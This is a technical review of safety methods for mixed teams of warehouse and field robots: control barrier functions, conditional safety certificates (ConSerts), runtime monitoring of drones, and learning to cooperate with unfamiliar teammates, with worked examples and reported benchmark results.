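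The program updates its conclusions whenever two entities come within 7 metres of each other or move out of that range, and at every pick-up and drop. It postpones a pick-up that would immediately break a rule, for example if a person is standing a metre from the container. Each active rule becomes a braking barrier, and each robot solves its own quadratic program. Since a person may speed up towards a robot, the filter subtracts 0.5 m/s², the assumed maximum human acceleration, from the robot's braking deceleration.

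### When a new class can inherit a certificate

In this warehouse, a Drone can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s² along each axis, a LightDrone at 3 and a HeavyDrone at 1. A HeavyDrone is a kind of Drone, so it must keep the distance from people set for Drones, but how hard it can brake depends on its weight and motors.

Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate test for motion. A new class is a *dynamic subtype* of its parent if, in every state, it can produce every motion that the parent can. The new class can then take any action that kept the parent safe, so the parent's certificate also applies to it. Both classes must also be subject to the same rules, hold their loads in the same position and use the same braking value in their barriers.

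For the simulated robots, which can accelerate in any direction up to a limit on each axis, the test reduces to comparing those limits. The LightDrone passes and keeps the Drone's figure of 2, although it could brake harder. The HeavyDrone fails and gets its own figure of 1. With this figure, it can satisfy any one of its constraints while the barrier is not negative, but engineers still have to establish a certificate for a team that includes it. Wu and colleagues also prove that the test is exact for robots of this type. If a newcomer with weaker brakes inherits the parent's figure, there are states in which its barrier is positive but it can no longer avoid entering a forbidden zone.

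They tested this by flying a HeavyDrone towards a person who walked straight at it, from 91 starting states that were safe for its true brakes. With the Drone's braking figure and γ = 30, the HeavyDrone came closer than the 1-metre minimum in 48 per cent of the encounters, and at worst came within 0.75 metres. It never came too close when the filter used its own braking figure. At γ = 1 the wrong figure caused no violations, because the filter braked early enough to make up for the error. An engineer who tested only this cautious setting could therefore approve the wrong figure and discover the error after someone raised γ to speed up deliveries.

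### Why three robots can break a rule that works for two

Even with correct braking figures, collision avoidance can fail for a robot between two others. A barrier for two robots relies on both braking fully, but the robot in the middle cannot back away from both of the others at once.

Suppose three carts stand in a line, each able to accelerate at 1 m/s² along each axis, and their centres must stay at least 30 centimetres apart. The middle cart is at rest, and the outer two approach it at 0.3 m/s from 33 centimetres away on either side. An outer cart needs 4.5 centimetres to stop by itself but has only 3. Its barrier is still positive because the pair would need only 2.25 centimetres if the middle cart backed away equally hard. Both outer carts rely on this, but the middle cart can't back away from both at once. If the outer carts brake fully, they end up 57 centimetres apart, so at least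 one is within 28.5 centimetres of the middle cart along the line. Swerving sideways at full power increases this distance to only 29.9 centimetres, which is still less than the required 30.

Wu and colleagues prove that no controller can avoid a violation from such states. Designing every barrier for weaker braking than the robots actually have helps only up to a certain team size. If the barriers use a fraction θ of the true braking, a chain of more than 1 + 1/θ robots can still reach such a state, so four robots are enough when θ is one half.

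They call it a conflict when a robot could satisfy each of its constraints separately but not all of them together. They prove that, if the braking figures are correct and every rule starts with some margin, the system can become unsafe only after a conflict. Wang and colleagues had already reported that crowding could leave their filter without a solution, and that robots with conflicting goals could deadlock, which is safe but keeps them from making their deliveries. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives methods for certifying in advance where a filter will have a solution, but only for systems with linear equations of motion.

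### Results from the simulated warehouse

Wu and colleagues simulated a 12 by 12 metre floor with two drones, four carriers, two rovers and four people who ignored the robots. They ran 100 episodes of 40 seconds in each of five scenarios, and counted an episode as a violation if any required distance was broken even once. For comparison, they built two filters from a hand-written table of the known classes. For anything unlisted, one used average or ordinary values and the other used the most cautious value in the table. The last column below shows OntoCBF with a learned policy in place of the simple controller that steers each robot towards its goal.

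| Episodes with a violation (%) | Table filter | Table with cautious defaults | OntoCBF | OntoCBF with learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes, 8 robots | 20 | 20 | 22 | 12 |
| New robot classes | 89 | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| New load class | 99 | 20 | 22 | 12 |
| New combinations of robot and load | 100 | 28 | 40 | 26 |
| Known classes, 32 robots | 67 | 67 | 70 | 65 |

With new classes or combinations, the table filter violated safety in 89 to 100 per cent of episodes, mostly because it lacked the right distances. For example, it kept chemicals only 0.8 metres from people. OntoCBF violated safety in 20 to 40 per cent of episodes in the same scenarios, and in 20 to 70 per cent across all five. Its result in each episode was the same with chemicals as with the hazardous loads it already covered, because the same rules applied to both.

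The cautious table was safer than OntoCBF in every scenario, though some of the gaps are too small to mean much with 100 episodes. But it allowed only 65 per cent as many deliveries with the new robots, because it also barred the new drones from the zone that drones may cross. Its cautious braking value was safe only because no newcomer braked more weakly than the weakest robot already listed. The case for the ontology therefore rests on keeping the fleet productive and on needing less rewriting, since 10 new statements covered all the new classes and combinations, while the table needed 18 entries.

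In the distinct scenarios, OntoCBF failed to keep a required distance 466 times, each within a second after a conflict. Most intrusions were shallow, with a median maximum depth of 10 to 17 per cent of the required distance, or 20 to 34 centimetres for a hazardous load. In more than half of the cases, the robot was not moving towards the person or object when the violation began. The person might have walked into its space while another constraint kept it from retreating.

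The 70 per cent figure comes from a floor four times as large, with 32 robots and no new classes. Some of the increase would be expected from the larger size alone, since four separate floors, each with a 22 per cent chance of a violation, would produce at least one in 63 per cent of episodes. But the average time in violation rose nearly eightfold, from about 0.3 to 2.4 seconds per episode, so the larger group also seems to have spent more time in violation per robot.

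Better coordination could prevent some conflicts. Some joint action satisfied every constraint at 94.4 per cent of the states the eight-robot team visited, but the separate filters all found a solution at only 92.4 per cent. This was because each robot had to do a fixed share of the braking, even when a neighbour could have done more.

Wu and colleagues also trained a policy by reinforcement learning with the filter running, and the robots lost reward whenever the filter's program had no solution. Training included only the known classes, yet the rate of unsolvable programs fell by 18 to 41 per cent across the scenarios. Safety violations also fell, from 20–70 to 11–65 per cent of episodes, with little change in deliveries. Without the filter, however, the same policy violated safety in every episode.

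### A learned barrier that uses motion abilities

With OntoCBF, someone has to classify each newcomer. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation*, describe each robot by how it can move instead of by a class name. For each direction, they calculate how much the robot could change its velocity within a short time, given its current speed and its limits. Together these values form a profile, which for a car-like robot is different at low speed than at high speed. They compress the profile into a short list of numbers and attach it to the robot's node in a graph whose links hold the relative positions and speeds of nearby robots. One neural network learns a barrier value from the graph, and another learns to steer.

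The networks were trained with eight robots of four types: one that could move in any direction, two with different limits on driving and turning, and one that moved like a car. The tests used a larger area with up to 128 robots, or with 32 robots and up to 32 obstacles. With 128 robots of the types used in training, 98.9 per cent of the robots completed their runs without coming too close to anything, and 95.2 per cent also reached their goals. These figures are not comparable with OntoCBF's because they count robots rather than episodes. On average, about 1.4 of the 128 robots came too close in each run, so the proportion of episodes with a failure could be much higher than 1.1 per cent.

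To test how the method handles a new kind of robot, Kim and colleagues trained it without car-like robots and added them afterwards. In groups of 128 robots, it kept about 42 percentage points more of the car-like robots safe than methods that identify robots by type. It also did 23 points better than a version that described each robot's general limits but not its current state. However, average safety across the test settings was 86 per cent when car-like robots were left out of training, compared with 98 per cent when every type was included.

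The method handled a forward-only robot more easily, with safety again at 98 per cent. This robot is essentially a car-like robot without reverse, and the networks had trained with car-like robots. Changing the steering limit from 40 to 30 or 50 degrees also made little difference. The method seems to extend well to variations on familiar robots and less well to a type that moves in a new way. These tests measured only whether robots arrived safely, whereas other learned policies are designed to keep a shared task going after a team member loses an ability.

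Kim and colleagues prove that robots that start safe stay safe if the learned barrier is non-negative only in collision-free states and the robots' actions always satisfy the barrier condition. Nobody has proved that the trained networks meet either requirement. The quadratic program that enforces the barrier condition runs only during training, so no filter corrects the policy's actions afterwards. OntoCBF keeps its filter running and can handle people and hazardous loads, which the learned method does not cover.

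A small trial used five identical wheeled robots, with software restricting some of them to moving like a car or only forwards. In the run that Kim and colleagues illustrate, their method avoided collisions, but two methods based on robot types did not. This suggests that the policy can control real motors, but one run is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

### What the simulations leave out

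The simulations gave the filters exact positions and speeds, and commands took effect without delay. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the 4 m/s drone in the earlier example would travel 0.8 metres further before braking and stop that far inside the margin. Wu and colleagues add 5 centimetres to each required distance. A drone at its usual 1.5 m/s travels 7.5 centimetres in the 0.05 seconds between commands, and the proofs do not account for this interval because they assume continuous control. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a barrier can still keep a system within a region when disturbances act on it, but this region is larger than the original safe set.

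The simulated people never accelerated at more than 0.5 m/s², but someone who stumbles or starts to run can exceed that. The robots' braking limits also stayed at their listed values, but a real robot's brakes may weaken under a heavy load or after an update. If maker B's update leaves the carts' class unchanged, OntoCBF will keep using the old figure until someone enters a new one. Conditional safety certificates could let machines exchange such figures when they connect.

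Wu and colleagues tested one kind of wrong entry. In each of 100 episodes, a faulty transponder reported for three seconds that a worker was also a rover. With a filter that accepted the label and treated the worker as a robot, 60 episodes had a violation during the fault or in the two seconds after it. OntoCBF detected the error every time, because its ontology does not allow anything to be both a person and a rover. It then braked the whole team, and four episodes still had a violation. The check works only when entries contradict each other, so it would miss a worker registered solely as a rover. None of the distance rules apply to an object with no specific class. Wu and colleagues suggest treating every unidentified object as a person, but the software that supplies the labels would have to set that default.

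## Safety certificates that machines check when they connect

After maker B's update, every safety filter in the warehouse that contains the old braking figure is wrong. To prevent this, each cart could carry a machine-readable statement of its safety guarantees, which other machines would check before relying on the cart. Engineers derive such statements from the safety case, a document they already write for single machines.

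A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For maker B's cart, the main claim might be that it will not run into a picker. Engineers break this into smaller claims, for example that the scanner detects a person three metres away and that the cart then stops within 1.05 metres. They keep dividing the claims until test results or calculations support each one. According to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), such arguments are common in the car, rail, aerospace and healthcare industries, but making them for systems with many dissimilar connected parts takes a lot of time, money and labour.

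This work grows quickly when machines from different makers can connect. Suppose farmers can choose from ten tractors, 20 balers and five crop scanners. That makes 1,000 combinations, or 8,000 if two software versions of each machine are in use. One new tractor with a single version would then add 400. *ConSerts*, a summary by Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute that developed the best-known alternative, calls it virtually impossible to finish a safety case at design time for systems that form only in operation.

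### Promises with conditions

The institute's alternative is the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert. Unlike an ordinary certificate, which makes a fixed statement about a machine, a ConSert contains several possible guarantees and the conditions under which each one holds. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues explain in *WAP* (2021, first published in 2015) that safety experts, an independent organisation or an authority must still check the underlying safety argument by hand before issuing the certificate. The machines only check whether the conditions hold.

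A guarantee is a promise that a machine makes under certain conditions. These can include demands, which are guarantees the machine needs from other machines, and runtime evidence, which is any other yes-or-no check it can make while operating, such as a check of the air temperature. A Boolean function, a formula made of "and" and "or", connects the conditions to the guarantee.

The overtaking accident in the warehouse shows how this could work. Let *g* be the guarantee that a maker B cart can safely pass a stationary vehicle at normal speed. The demand *D* is that the other vehicle reports any person near it. *R*₁ is evidence that the direct radio link to that vehicle works, and *R*₂ is evidence that the link through the back-office server works. The function is then

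*g* = *D* ∧ (*R*₁ ∨ *R*₂)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A maker A cart gives no guarantee to report people, so *D* is false, and *g* is false however good the radio link is. The maker B cart has to use a weaker guarantee, such as waiting behind the vehicle. Certificates usually rank their guarantees, and the machine uses the best one that currently holds. Because the functions contain no "not", it is also safe to treat a missing answer as a "no", which can only remove guarantees.

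This would have prevented the collision only if maker B's engineers had realised that their overtaking rule depended on reports from other vehicles. The manual check gives them a chance to notice, since they have to show that the guarantee follows from the listed conditions. If they still miss the dependency, it won't be listed and the machines can't check it.

### A tractor and a baler

Schneider, Trapp and colleagues illustrate the method with a tractor from one maker and a round baler from another. The baler uses a function called tractor implement management to control the tractor's speed and steering as the two drive along a row of cut crop. A scanner on the front of the tractor can measure the row ahead. When the bale is large enough, the tractor stops and the baler ejects it. At the time, products with this function worked only in fixed pairs of tractor and implement that the makers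 had analysed together.

One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself when it should be standing still. The farm machinery standard ISO 25119 assigns an integrity level to the requirement to prevent this, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the parts that fulfil it. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could prevent it, and how often people are exposed. Here the harm is life-threatening and nobody could prevent it, so the level depends only on exposure. Near housing, bystanders are at risk for 1 to 10 per cent of the operating time, which requires level d. Elsewhere they are at risk for 0.1 to 1 per cent of the time, so the less strict level c is enough.

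The baling application therefore has three possible guarantees. The highest allows full automation anywhere, and the middle one allows it only in certain areas. The default always holds but permits very little: the baler may not steer the tractor or make it move off from a standstill. If the result depended only on the tractor's guarantee and on a position check using GPS and a map, it would look like this:

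| Tractor's guarantee against moving off by itself | Near housing | Away from housing |
|---|---|---|
| Level d | Full automation | Full automation |
| Level c | Default only | Full automation |
| Lower, or none | Default only | Default only |

The machines evaluate their certificates from the leaves of a tree to its root. The leaves are devices that need nothing from other systems, such as the scanner. They check their own runtime evidence and pass their guarantees upwards. Each machine higher up compares the guarantees it receives with its demands and works out its own guarantees. The final evaluation, at the root, determines what the baling application may do. Each maker has to consider only the machines its product interacts with directly, so 35 products need 35 certificates instead of 1,000 safety cases.

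Safe systems can be unsafe in combination, so someone must still be responsible for the safety of the whole. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) proposes that one system organise each cooperation and be responsible for its safety while it lasts. In the farm example, the makers agree that the baling application has this role, so the baler's maker has to analyse the hazards of the complete combination. Two carts that meet by chance in a warehouse aisle have no such organiser. The operator could give the role to the dispatcher, but the dispatcher's maker would then have to analyse the hazards of the whole hall.

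*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) adds constraints that come from outside the group. A robotaxi can endanger people far away by delaying the emergency services, so it must also obey limits set by the city's transport system. A warehouse might likewise forbid any combination of carts from blocking a fire exit, even when each cart could stop there safely.

Farmers already use a simpler kind of certificate. Tractor Implement Management (TIM) lets an implement control the tractor pulling it. The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), an association of equipment makers, launched a certified version in 2019, as OPE Plus reports in *AEF debuts new Tractor Implement Management landing page*. AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)* explains that the two machines check each other's digital certificates when they first connect, and that the farmer can use TIM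 only if the check succeeds. The certificate shows that a product has passed a conformance test. It doesn't adjust the permitted level of automation to the field, and the manufacturers alone remain responsible for safety.

### Records for a machine's whole life

A ConSert covers only the moment when machines work out what they can do together. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues therefore describe it as an early form of a larger record, the digital dependability identity, which contains the machine's safety requirements, the arguments and evidence that the machine meets them, and models of how faults spread through it. The maker creates this record during design, issues it with the machine and keeps it up to date throughout the machine's life.

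In the warehouse, maker B would have to revise this record whenever it changed the brakes. If the dispatcher requires a guarantee that each cart can stop within the usual gap, the updated carts can no longer provide it, and the dispatcher has to choose a wider gap. But if maker B ships the update without recalculating the stopping distance, the carts will still present the old guarantee.

Makers could also use the record before a machine reaches the warehouse. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues propose a central registry where a maker can check whether its new product would work safely with machines already in use. The records would leave out details suppliers want to keep secret. The EU project *DEIS*, which developed the idea, planned to apply it to railways, where the signalling equipment on a train and beside the track often comes from different vendors (Armengaud, Macher and colleagues,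 2017).

Armengaud and colleagues also ask how much safety reasoning a machine could do for itself. With ConSerts, engineers write the whole argument and leave only known gaps for the machine to fill, such as whether a neighbour brakes hard enough. A more capable machine could run prepared tests in operation to gather missing evidence, or even change the tests. At the extreme, it would repeat the hazard analysis and set new safety goals, which Armengaud and colleagues consider hardly conceivable at present. If a drone joins a hall whose engineers never considered aircraft, the carts can't use their ConSerts to identify the new hazards. They can fall back on their default guarantees, but even those may hold only if nothing lands on the carts.

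### Three drones and a failing battery

SESAME, an EU project that ran from 2021 to 2023, made these identities executable. Its version adds software that monitors the machine in operation, diagnoses faults and proposes a response. In *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations*, Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025) tested this version with three drones that scanned an area for missing people, in field flights and in simulation.

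Each drone had one ConSert for navigation and another for general reliability. The best navigation guarantee required an accuracy better than half a metre. Weaker guarantees allowed errors of up to a metre, and if none held, the drone had to make an emergency landing. A third ConSert combined the results to determine whether the drone should continue, hold its position, return or land. A mission-level program then combined the results from all three drones. It could let the mission continue as planned, give a failing drone's tasks to the others, or conclude that the drones could not finish the job.

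In the main safety test, one drone's battery overheated and its charge fell from 80 to 40 per cent 250 seconds into a mission that would take about 510 seconds. In the comparison run without SESAME's software, the drone stopped work at once and returned for a new battery, which Nikolaou and colleagues estimated would take 60 seconds. With the software, it continued until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9 at about 510 seconds, when it had just finished its job. Availability, which normally means the share of time a system is ready for work, was about 91 per cent with the software and 80 per cent without it.

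The gain came from letting a damaged drone fly for another 260 seconds, so the figures don't show that the software reduced risk. If the estimate was right, nine out of ten drones in that condition would fail. By then, the comparison drone had landed and received a new battery. A rescue team might still accept the danger over an empty hillside if someone could die because of a minute's delay, but probably not over a crowd. To show that the software made flying safer, Nikolaou and colleagues would have had to compare crashes or expected harm. They could also have tested a third option, in which the damaged drone lands and the other two take over its area.

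The estimate itself came from a tool called SafeDrones. Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues (2022), in *SafeDrones*, describe an earlier version for a single drone. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts can lead to the loss of the drone, and updates the probabilities in flight. For the processor, it calculates how much heat shortens the expected life:

acceleration = exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₀ − 1/*T*)]

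*T* is the current temperature and *T*₀ the reference temperature, both in kelvins, *E* is an energy that describes how sensitive the part is to heat, and *k* is a physical constant. With the paper's values, a processor that lasts 1,000 hours on average at 29 °C would last about 340 hours at 60 °C. The battery estimate depends instead on the charge, which the model divides into four bands of 25 per cent.

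That version would handle an overheating battery poorly. Temperature affects only the processor estimate, so the model treats a battery that has suddenly lost half its charge much like one that has reached 40 per cent through normal use. Aslansefat and colleagues also assume that the monitoring makes no errors. They had already used the 0.9 threshold, but state that safety experts should set the value and that it can vary with the mission and the time needed to land.

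All three drones in the SESAME trial were the same model, so the trial did not test whether certificates from different makers work together. CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, the official project summary, reports that industrial evaluations showed significant improvements for robotics engineers, but it gives no accident or failure rates.

The spoofing test is closer to evidence of safety. False messages in the drones' control software drew one drone off its planned path. An intrusion detector flagged suspicious network traffic, and another program compared the alerts with an attack tree, a diagram of the steps an intruder could take to reach a goal. The software detected the attack immediately, and the ConSerts started a backup method of navigation. Nearby drones can use their cameras to estimate an affected drone's position, and one of them helped the spoofed drone land safely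 without GPS. However, the trial covered only one known type of attack, and Nikolaou and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. The program can recognise only the attack routes that the tree's designers have identified.

### Agreeing on what the words mean

Machines can compare a guarantee with a demand only if both define their terms the same way. Maker A might measure stopping distance from the moment the scanner detects an obstacle, and maker B from the moment the brakes engage. If a maker B cart moving at 1.5 metres per second takes 0.2 seconds to engage its brakes after detecting an obstacle, the two figures for the same stop differ by 30 centimetres. A dispatcher that ignored the difference could accept a cart that needs more room to stop than its certificate indicates.

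Schneider, Reich and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of shared formats and protocols is a significant obstacle. Without shared formats and protocols, each machine must assume the worst about the others, which is safe but slow. Several groups have proposed common formats, including a general format for safety cases that the DEIS project adopted. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) presents software that uses a safety ontology as a shared vocabulary throughout the work on a safety argument.

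These proposals make agreement easier but can't replace it. Makers of farm machinery have an association and know roughly how a tractor and a baler will interact. But a warehouse may contain carts, a drone and a language-model dispatcher from three industries that have never agreed on how their products should interact.

### When the evidence is wrong or thin

A certificate can also be wrong because its runtime evidence is false. For example, the baler's map may be too old to show the playground beside the field. A digital signature doesn't reveal such errors, since it shows who issued the certificate but not whether its conditions hold now. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues note that the position check would itself have to be safe, then write "let us just assume this can be done". For full automation at level c, an engineer would have to examine the GPS receiver and the map as carefully as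 the brakes.

Engineers also need to correct the safety case when evidence from operation contradicts it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that traditional methods often keep evidence from development separate from evidence gathered in use, which makes the safety case hard to maintain as a system changes. If the carts repeatedly take longer to stop than their certificates state, a wider gap solves the immediate problem, but engineers still have to find out which claim was wrong.

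Another objection is that yes-or-no conditions hide uncertainty, since a sensor that barely passes its check counts the same as one that passes easily. Schneider, Reich and colleagues suggest calculating with probabilities as a next step. The 2025 work on causal risk analysis does this with Bayesian networks, which update the probability of a claim as the machine observes its operating conditions. Heavy rain, for example, could lower the probability that a camera will detect people reliably.

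*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) also separates doubt from lack of evidence. Subjective logic gives every claim a degree of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its usual form, *r* observations for a claim and *s* against it give

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

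Suppose a new cart has no stopping record, while an old one has stopped in time on 49 of 98 occasions. Starting from even odds, an ordinary probability estimate gives both a 50 per cent chance of stopping in time. Subjective logic gives the new cart an uncertainty of 1 and the old one an uncertainty of 0.02, with belief and disbelief at 0.49 each. The operator should therefore test the new cart and repair the old one.

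A cart must still either enter the aisle or wait, so somebody has to set a threshold that turns these numbers into a yes or a no. The drones' threshold of 0.9 shows how much depends on that choice. Better estimates can inform it, but people must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Certifying what a machine has learned

Learned components are the hardest to certify. An engineer can't fully specify what a person looks like to a camera, and Schneider, Reich and colleagues acknowledge that no method provides strong evidence that a neural network will work as intended in every situation. They recommend making a simpler part responsible for safety. In the warehouse, a learned program could recognise pickers early and slow the cart smoothly, while a laser scanner would trigger the brakes if any object came too close. The certificate would then depend on the scanner and the brakes.

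Software can also estimate how likely a learned component is to be wrong under current conditions, such as fog. Schneider, Reich and colleagues report that these estimates are often so high that machines would react too frequently, and they suggest combining estimates from successive moments. SESAME's software instead compares incoming images with the training data and examines activity inside the neural network. In one test, uncertainty about detecting people exceeded 90 per cent at high altitude, so the drone flew lower. Uncertainty then fell to about 75 per cent, and accuracy rose to 99.8 per cent.

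The uncertainty value is better read as a warning score than as a probability, since a detector that is right 99.8 per cent of the time does not have a 75 per cent chance of being wrong. This agrees with *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which rejects uncertainty estimates as safety guarantees on their own. It proposes using runtime checks to stop relying on a learned component once there is no longer enough evidence that it is competent.

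Shared learning makes the problem worse, because a fleet may replace a learned component overnight. If maker B's carts download a driving policy trained on maker A's data, any certificate whose argument relied on the old policy no longer applies. A certificate can remain valid if its argument relied only on a scanner and brakes that work independently of the policy, and the new policy does not drive the cart faster than those brakes allow.

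## Experiments on predicting unfamiliar teammates

A cart can learn from a neighbour's certificate how hard the neighbour brakes, but not whether it will turn left at the next crossing. To predict the turn, the cart needs a model of how the neighbour behaves. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes such a model as a function that takes some part of what an agent has observed so far and predicts something about another agent, such as its next action, its goal or the kind of behaviour it follows.

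### Three ways to model another agent

An agent can keep a list of types, each a full description of how a teammate might behave, and give every type a probability. Whenever the teammate acts, the agent raises the probability of the types that made the action likely and lowers the others. A few observations can be enough to pick a type from a short list, but somebody has to write or train the types first.

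It can also learn the teammate's policy from observation. The oldest version, fictitious play, dates from 1951 and estimates the probability of each action from how often the other player has chosen it so far. Newer versions train a neural network to predict actions from the situation. Learning the policy needs no list but usually takes more data, and Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable if the agent doesn't know the facts that the other's decisions depend on. If maker B's carts give way only when their batteries are more than half full, a cart that cannot see their battery levels will often guess wrong.

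Finally, an agent can reason about what its teammate believes, including what the teammate believes about the agent itself. A cart that has broken down behind a rack might work out that the drone still expects it at the loading ramp and will look for it there. This reasoning is most useful when two agents have seen different things.

### When a belief is slow to change

Suppose maker B offers two driving programs. A cart with the patient program gives way at 80 per cent of crossings, and a cart with the hurried program at 20 per cent. A maker A cart does not know which program its neighbour runs and starts with even odds. After each crossing it applies Bayes' rule:

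new odds = old odds × P(action | patient) / P(action | hurried)

Each time the neighbour gives way, the odds for "patient" grow by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. After ten such crossings in a row, the odds are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1.

That night, someone replaces the neighbour with a cart running the hurried program. Each refusal to give way now divides the odds that the neighbour is patient by four. Ten refusals in a row would bring the odds back to even, but the hurried cart also gives way at one crossing in five, so this takes about 17 crossings on average. Until then, the maker A cart treats the newcomer as probably patient.

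The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the neighbour's type never changes. Suppose the cart allows a 1 per cent chance before each crossing that the neighbour has switched to the other program. If *p* is the cart's probability that the neighbour is "patient", the cart first replaces *p* with 0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) and then applies Bayes' rule. The odds on "patient" then level off at about 297 to 1, however long the neighbour behaves patiently. After the swap they fall to 18.6, then 3.9, then 0.94, so the cart needs about three refusals to consider the other program more likely.

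The faster model is also more easily misled. A hurried cart will give way at three particular crossings in a row with a probability of 0.2³, or 1 in 125, and the maker A cart will then rate it as slightly more likely to be patient. Mistaking a patient cart for a hurried one only causes some needless waiting.

Neither version can identify a type that is missing from the list. Suppose a third program gives way at 60 per cent of crossings. In 50 crossings it will typically give way 30 times and refuse 20 times, so the odds under the first version are again 4¹⁰. The maker A cart then assigns a probability of almost 1 to its neighbour being patient, although the neighbour refuses twice as often as a patient cart would.

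Early modelling methods assumed fixed behaviour because tracking changes made the problem harder. More methods now allow for some change, but Albrecht and Stone still listed changing behaviour and open systems among the field's unsolved problems.

### How researchers test teamwork with strangers

Agents that learn together tend to develop habits, such as always passing on the left, that fail with anyone who has not learned them. Research on ad hoc teamwork therefore studies how one agent, the learner, can cooperate with teammates it has never trained with or agreed a plan with. Researchers first create a set of training partners, either by writing rules for them or by training them. The learner practises with these partners and is then tested with others it has not met. Its score is usually its return, the total reward in one game, averaged over the test partners.

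*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for such tests, adds a separate group of partners for choosing each method's settings, so that nobody tunes a method on the partners used in the final test. A low score may only mean that the partner was unskilled, so the benchmark also divides a learner's return by the best return that any known agent has achieved with the same partner. If a learner earns 30 points with a partner and the best known agent earns 40 with that partner, the learner scores 0.75.

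*JaxAHT* estimated the best possible return mainly by training a specialist for each partner. Learners trained with many partners sometimes did better than the specialists, so the researchers had to raise some of the estimates.

### Teams that change size

Early work on ad hoc teamwork kept the number of teammates constant. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) let teammates enter and leave during the game without notice. Its method, GPL, combines all the information about the team in a graph neural network, which can process any number of linked items.

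GPL has three parts. A network with a memory condenses each teammate's behaviour so far into a short list of numbers, which takes the place of a named type. A second network uses these numbers to predict how likely each teammate is to take each action. A third estimates how much a joint action *a* is worth to the learner, by adding a value for each agent's action and another for each pair of actions:

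*Q*(*a*) = Σⱼ *Q*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ) + Σⱼₖ *Q*ⱼₖ(*a*ⱼ, *a*ₖ)

The learner weights these values by the predicted probabilities and chooses whichever of its own actions has the highest expected total. A newcomer only adds terms to the sum, so the formula works for any team size. It also saves computing time, because five agents with six possible actions each have 7,776 joint actions but form only ten pairs with 36 combinations each.

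Rahman and colleagues tested GPL in three games. In level-based foraging, agents collect objects, some of which need several agents at once. In Wolfpack, at least two hunters must surround a prey animal, and in FortAttack, defenders shoot attackers trying to reach a fort. Teams had up to three members in training and up to five in the test. The table gives average test returns for the better of GPL's two versions in each game.

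| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL | 2.4 | 37.6 | 16.8 |
| Graph network with predictions as extra input | 1.8 | 30.9 | 8.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.4 | 20.6 | −3.5 |
| Agent from a jointly trained team (MADDPG) | 0.9 | 19.2 | −4.8 |

The method in the second row makes the same kind of predictions as GPL but has to learn how to use them. GPL did better, which suggests that how an agent uses its predictions matters as well as how good they are. Prediction mattered less in foraging, where a graph network that made no predictions scored 2.1.

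The learner could see the whole game. Every teammate kept the same type while it was on the team, so nothing like maker B's silent update could happen. New arrivals also seem to have come from the same pool of types in training and testing, so only the sizes and combinations of the teams would have been new. A longer paper on the same method, *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), notes that earlier studies of learners with a limited view kept the team fixed. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) objects that nobody had convincingly explained why GPL's way of adding up values should work, and proposes a theory and a revised method.

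### Results from 2025 and 2026

*JaxAHT* compared the main learning methods on foraging, a small version of the card game Hanabi, and Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes together. All methods of the same kind had equal amounts of training, and for most of them the researchers tried 140 combinations of settings per game. No method was best everywhere, but three did well overall and each came first in at least one task:

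- ROTATE, from 2025, repeatedly creates the partner with which the learner falls furthest short of what is possible, and then trains the learner with it.
- Fictitious Co-Play saves copies of independently trained agents at several stages, so that the learner practises with novices as well as experts.
- CoMeDi trains each new partner to work well with its own copies but badly with earlier partners, which produces different habits.

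Explicit models of the partner helped only in Overcooked. They made little difference in foraging, and in Hanabi the learners that used them scored markedly lower than a plain learner. The researchers suggest this is because Overcooked has roles. If one cook fetches onions, the other should serve dishes, so the right response depends heavily on who the partner is. The plain learner also had a memory and may have modelled its partners implicitly. A warehouse in which drones scan and carts carry also has roles, so explicit models may be worth using there.

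In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), Jing, Li and colleagues set a harder test, using a version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only nearby squares, recipes change after each delivery, and a wrong dish loses points. They trained sequence models, networks that read the history of a game and predict the next action, on records of play with 80 partners that had been trained by reinforcement learning. They hoped the models would recognise a new partner from its behaviour and improve from game to game without retraining. The test partners all followed hand-written rules and ranged from some that could do almost nothing alone to others that could run the kitchen by themselves.

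In familiar kitchens, the two main methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points. An agent that acted at random also averaged 7.4, because the most capable partners did the work for it. In unfamiliar kitchens, the two methods averaged 2.6 and 6.9, and the random agent averaged 8.0. Scores hardly rose over 100 games with the same partner. Larger models and longer histories helped a little in some cases but did not change the overall result.

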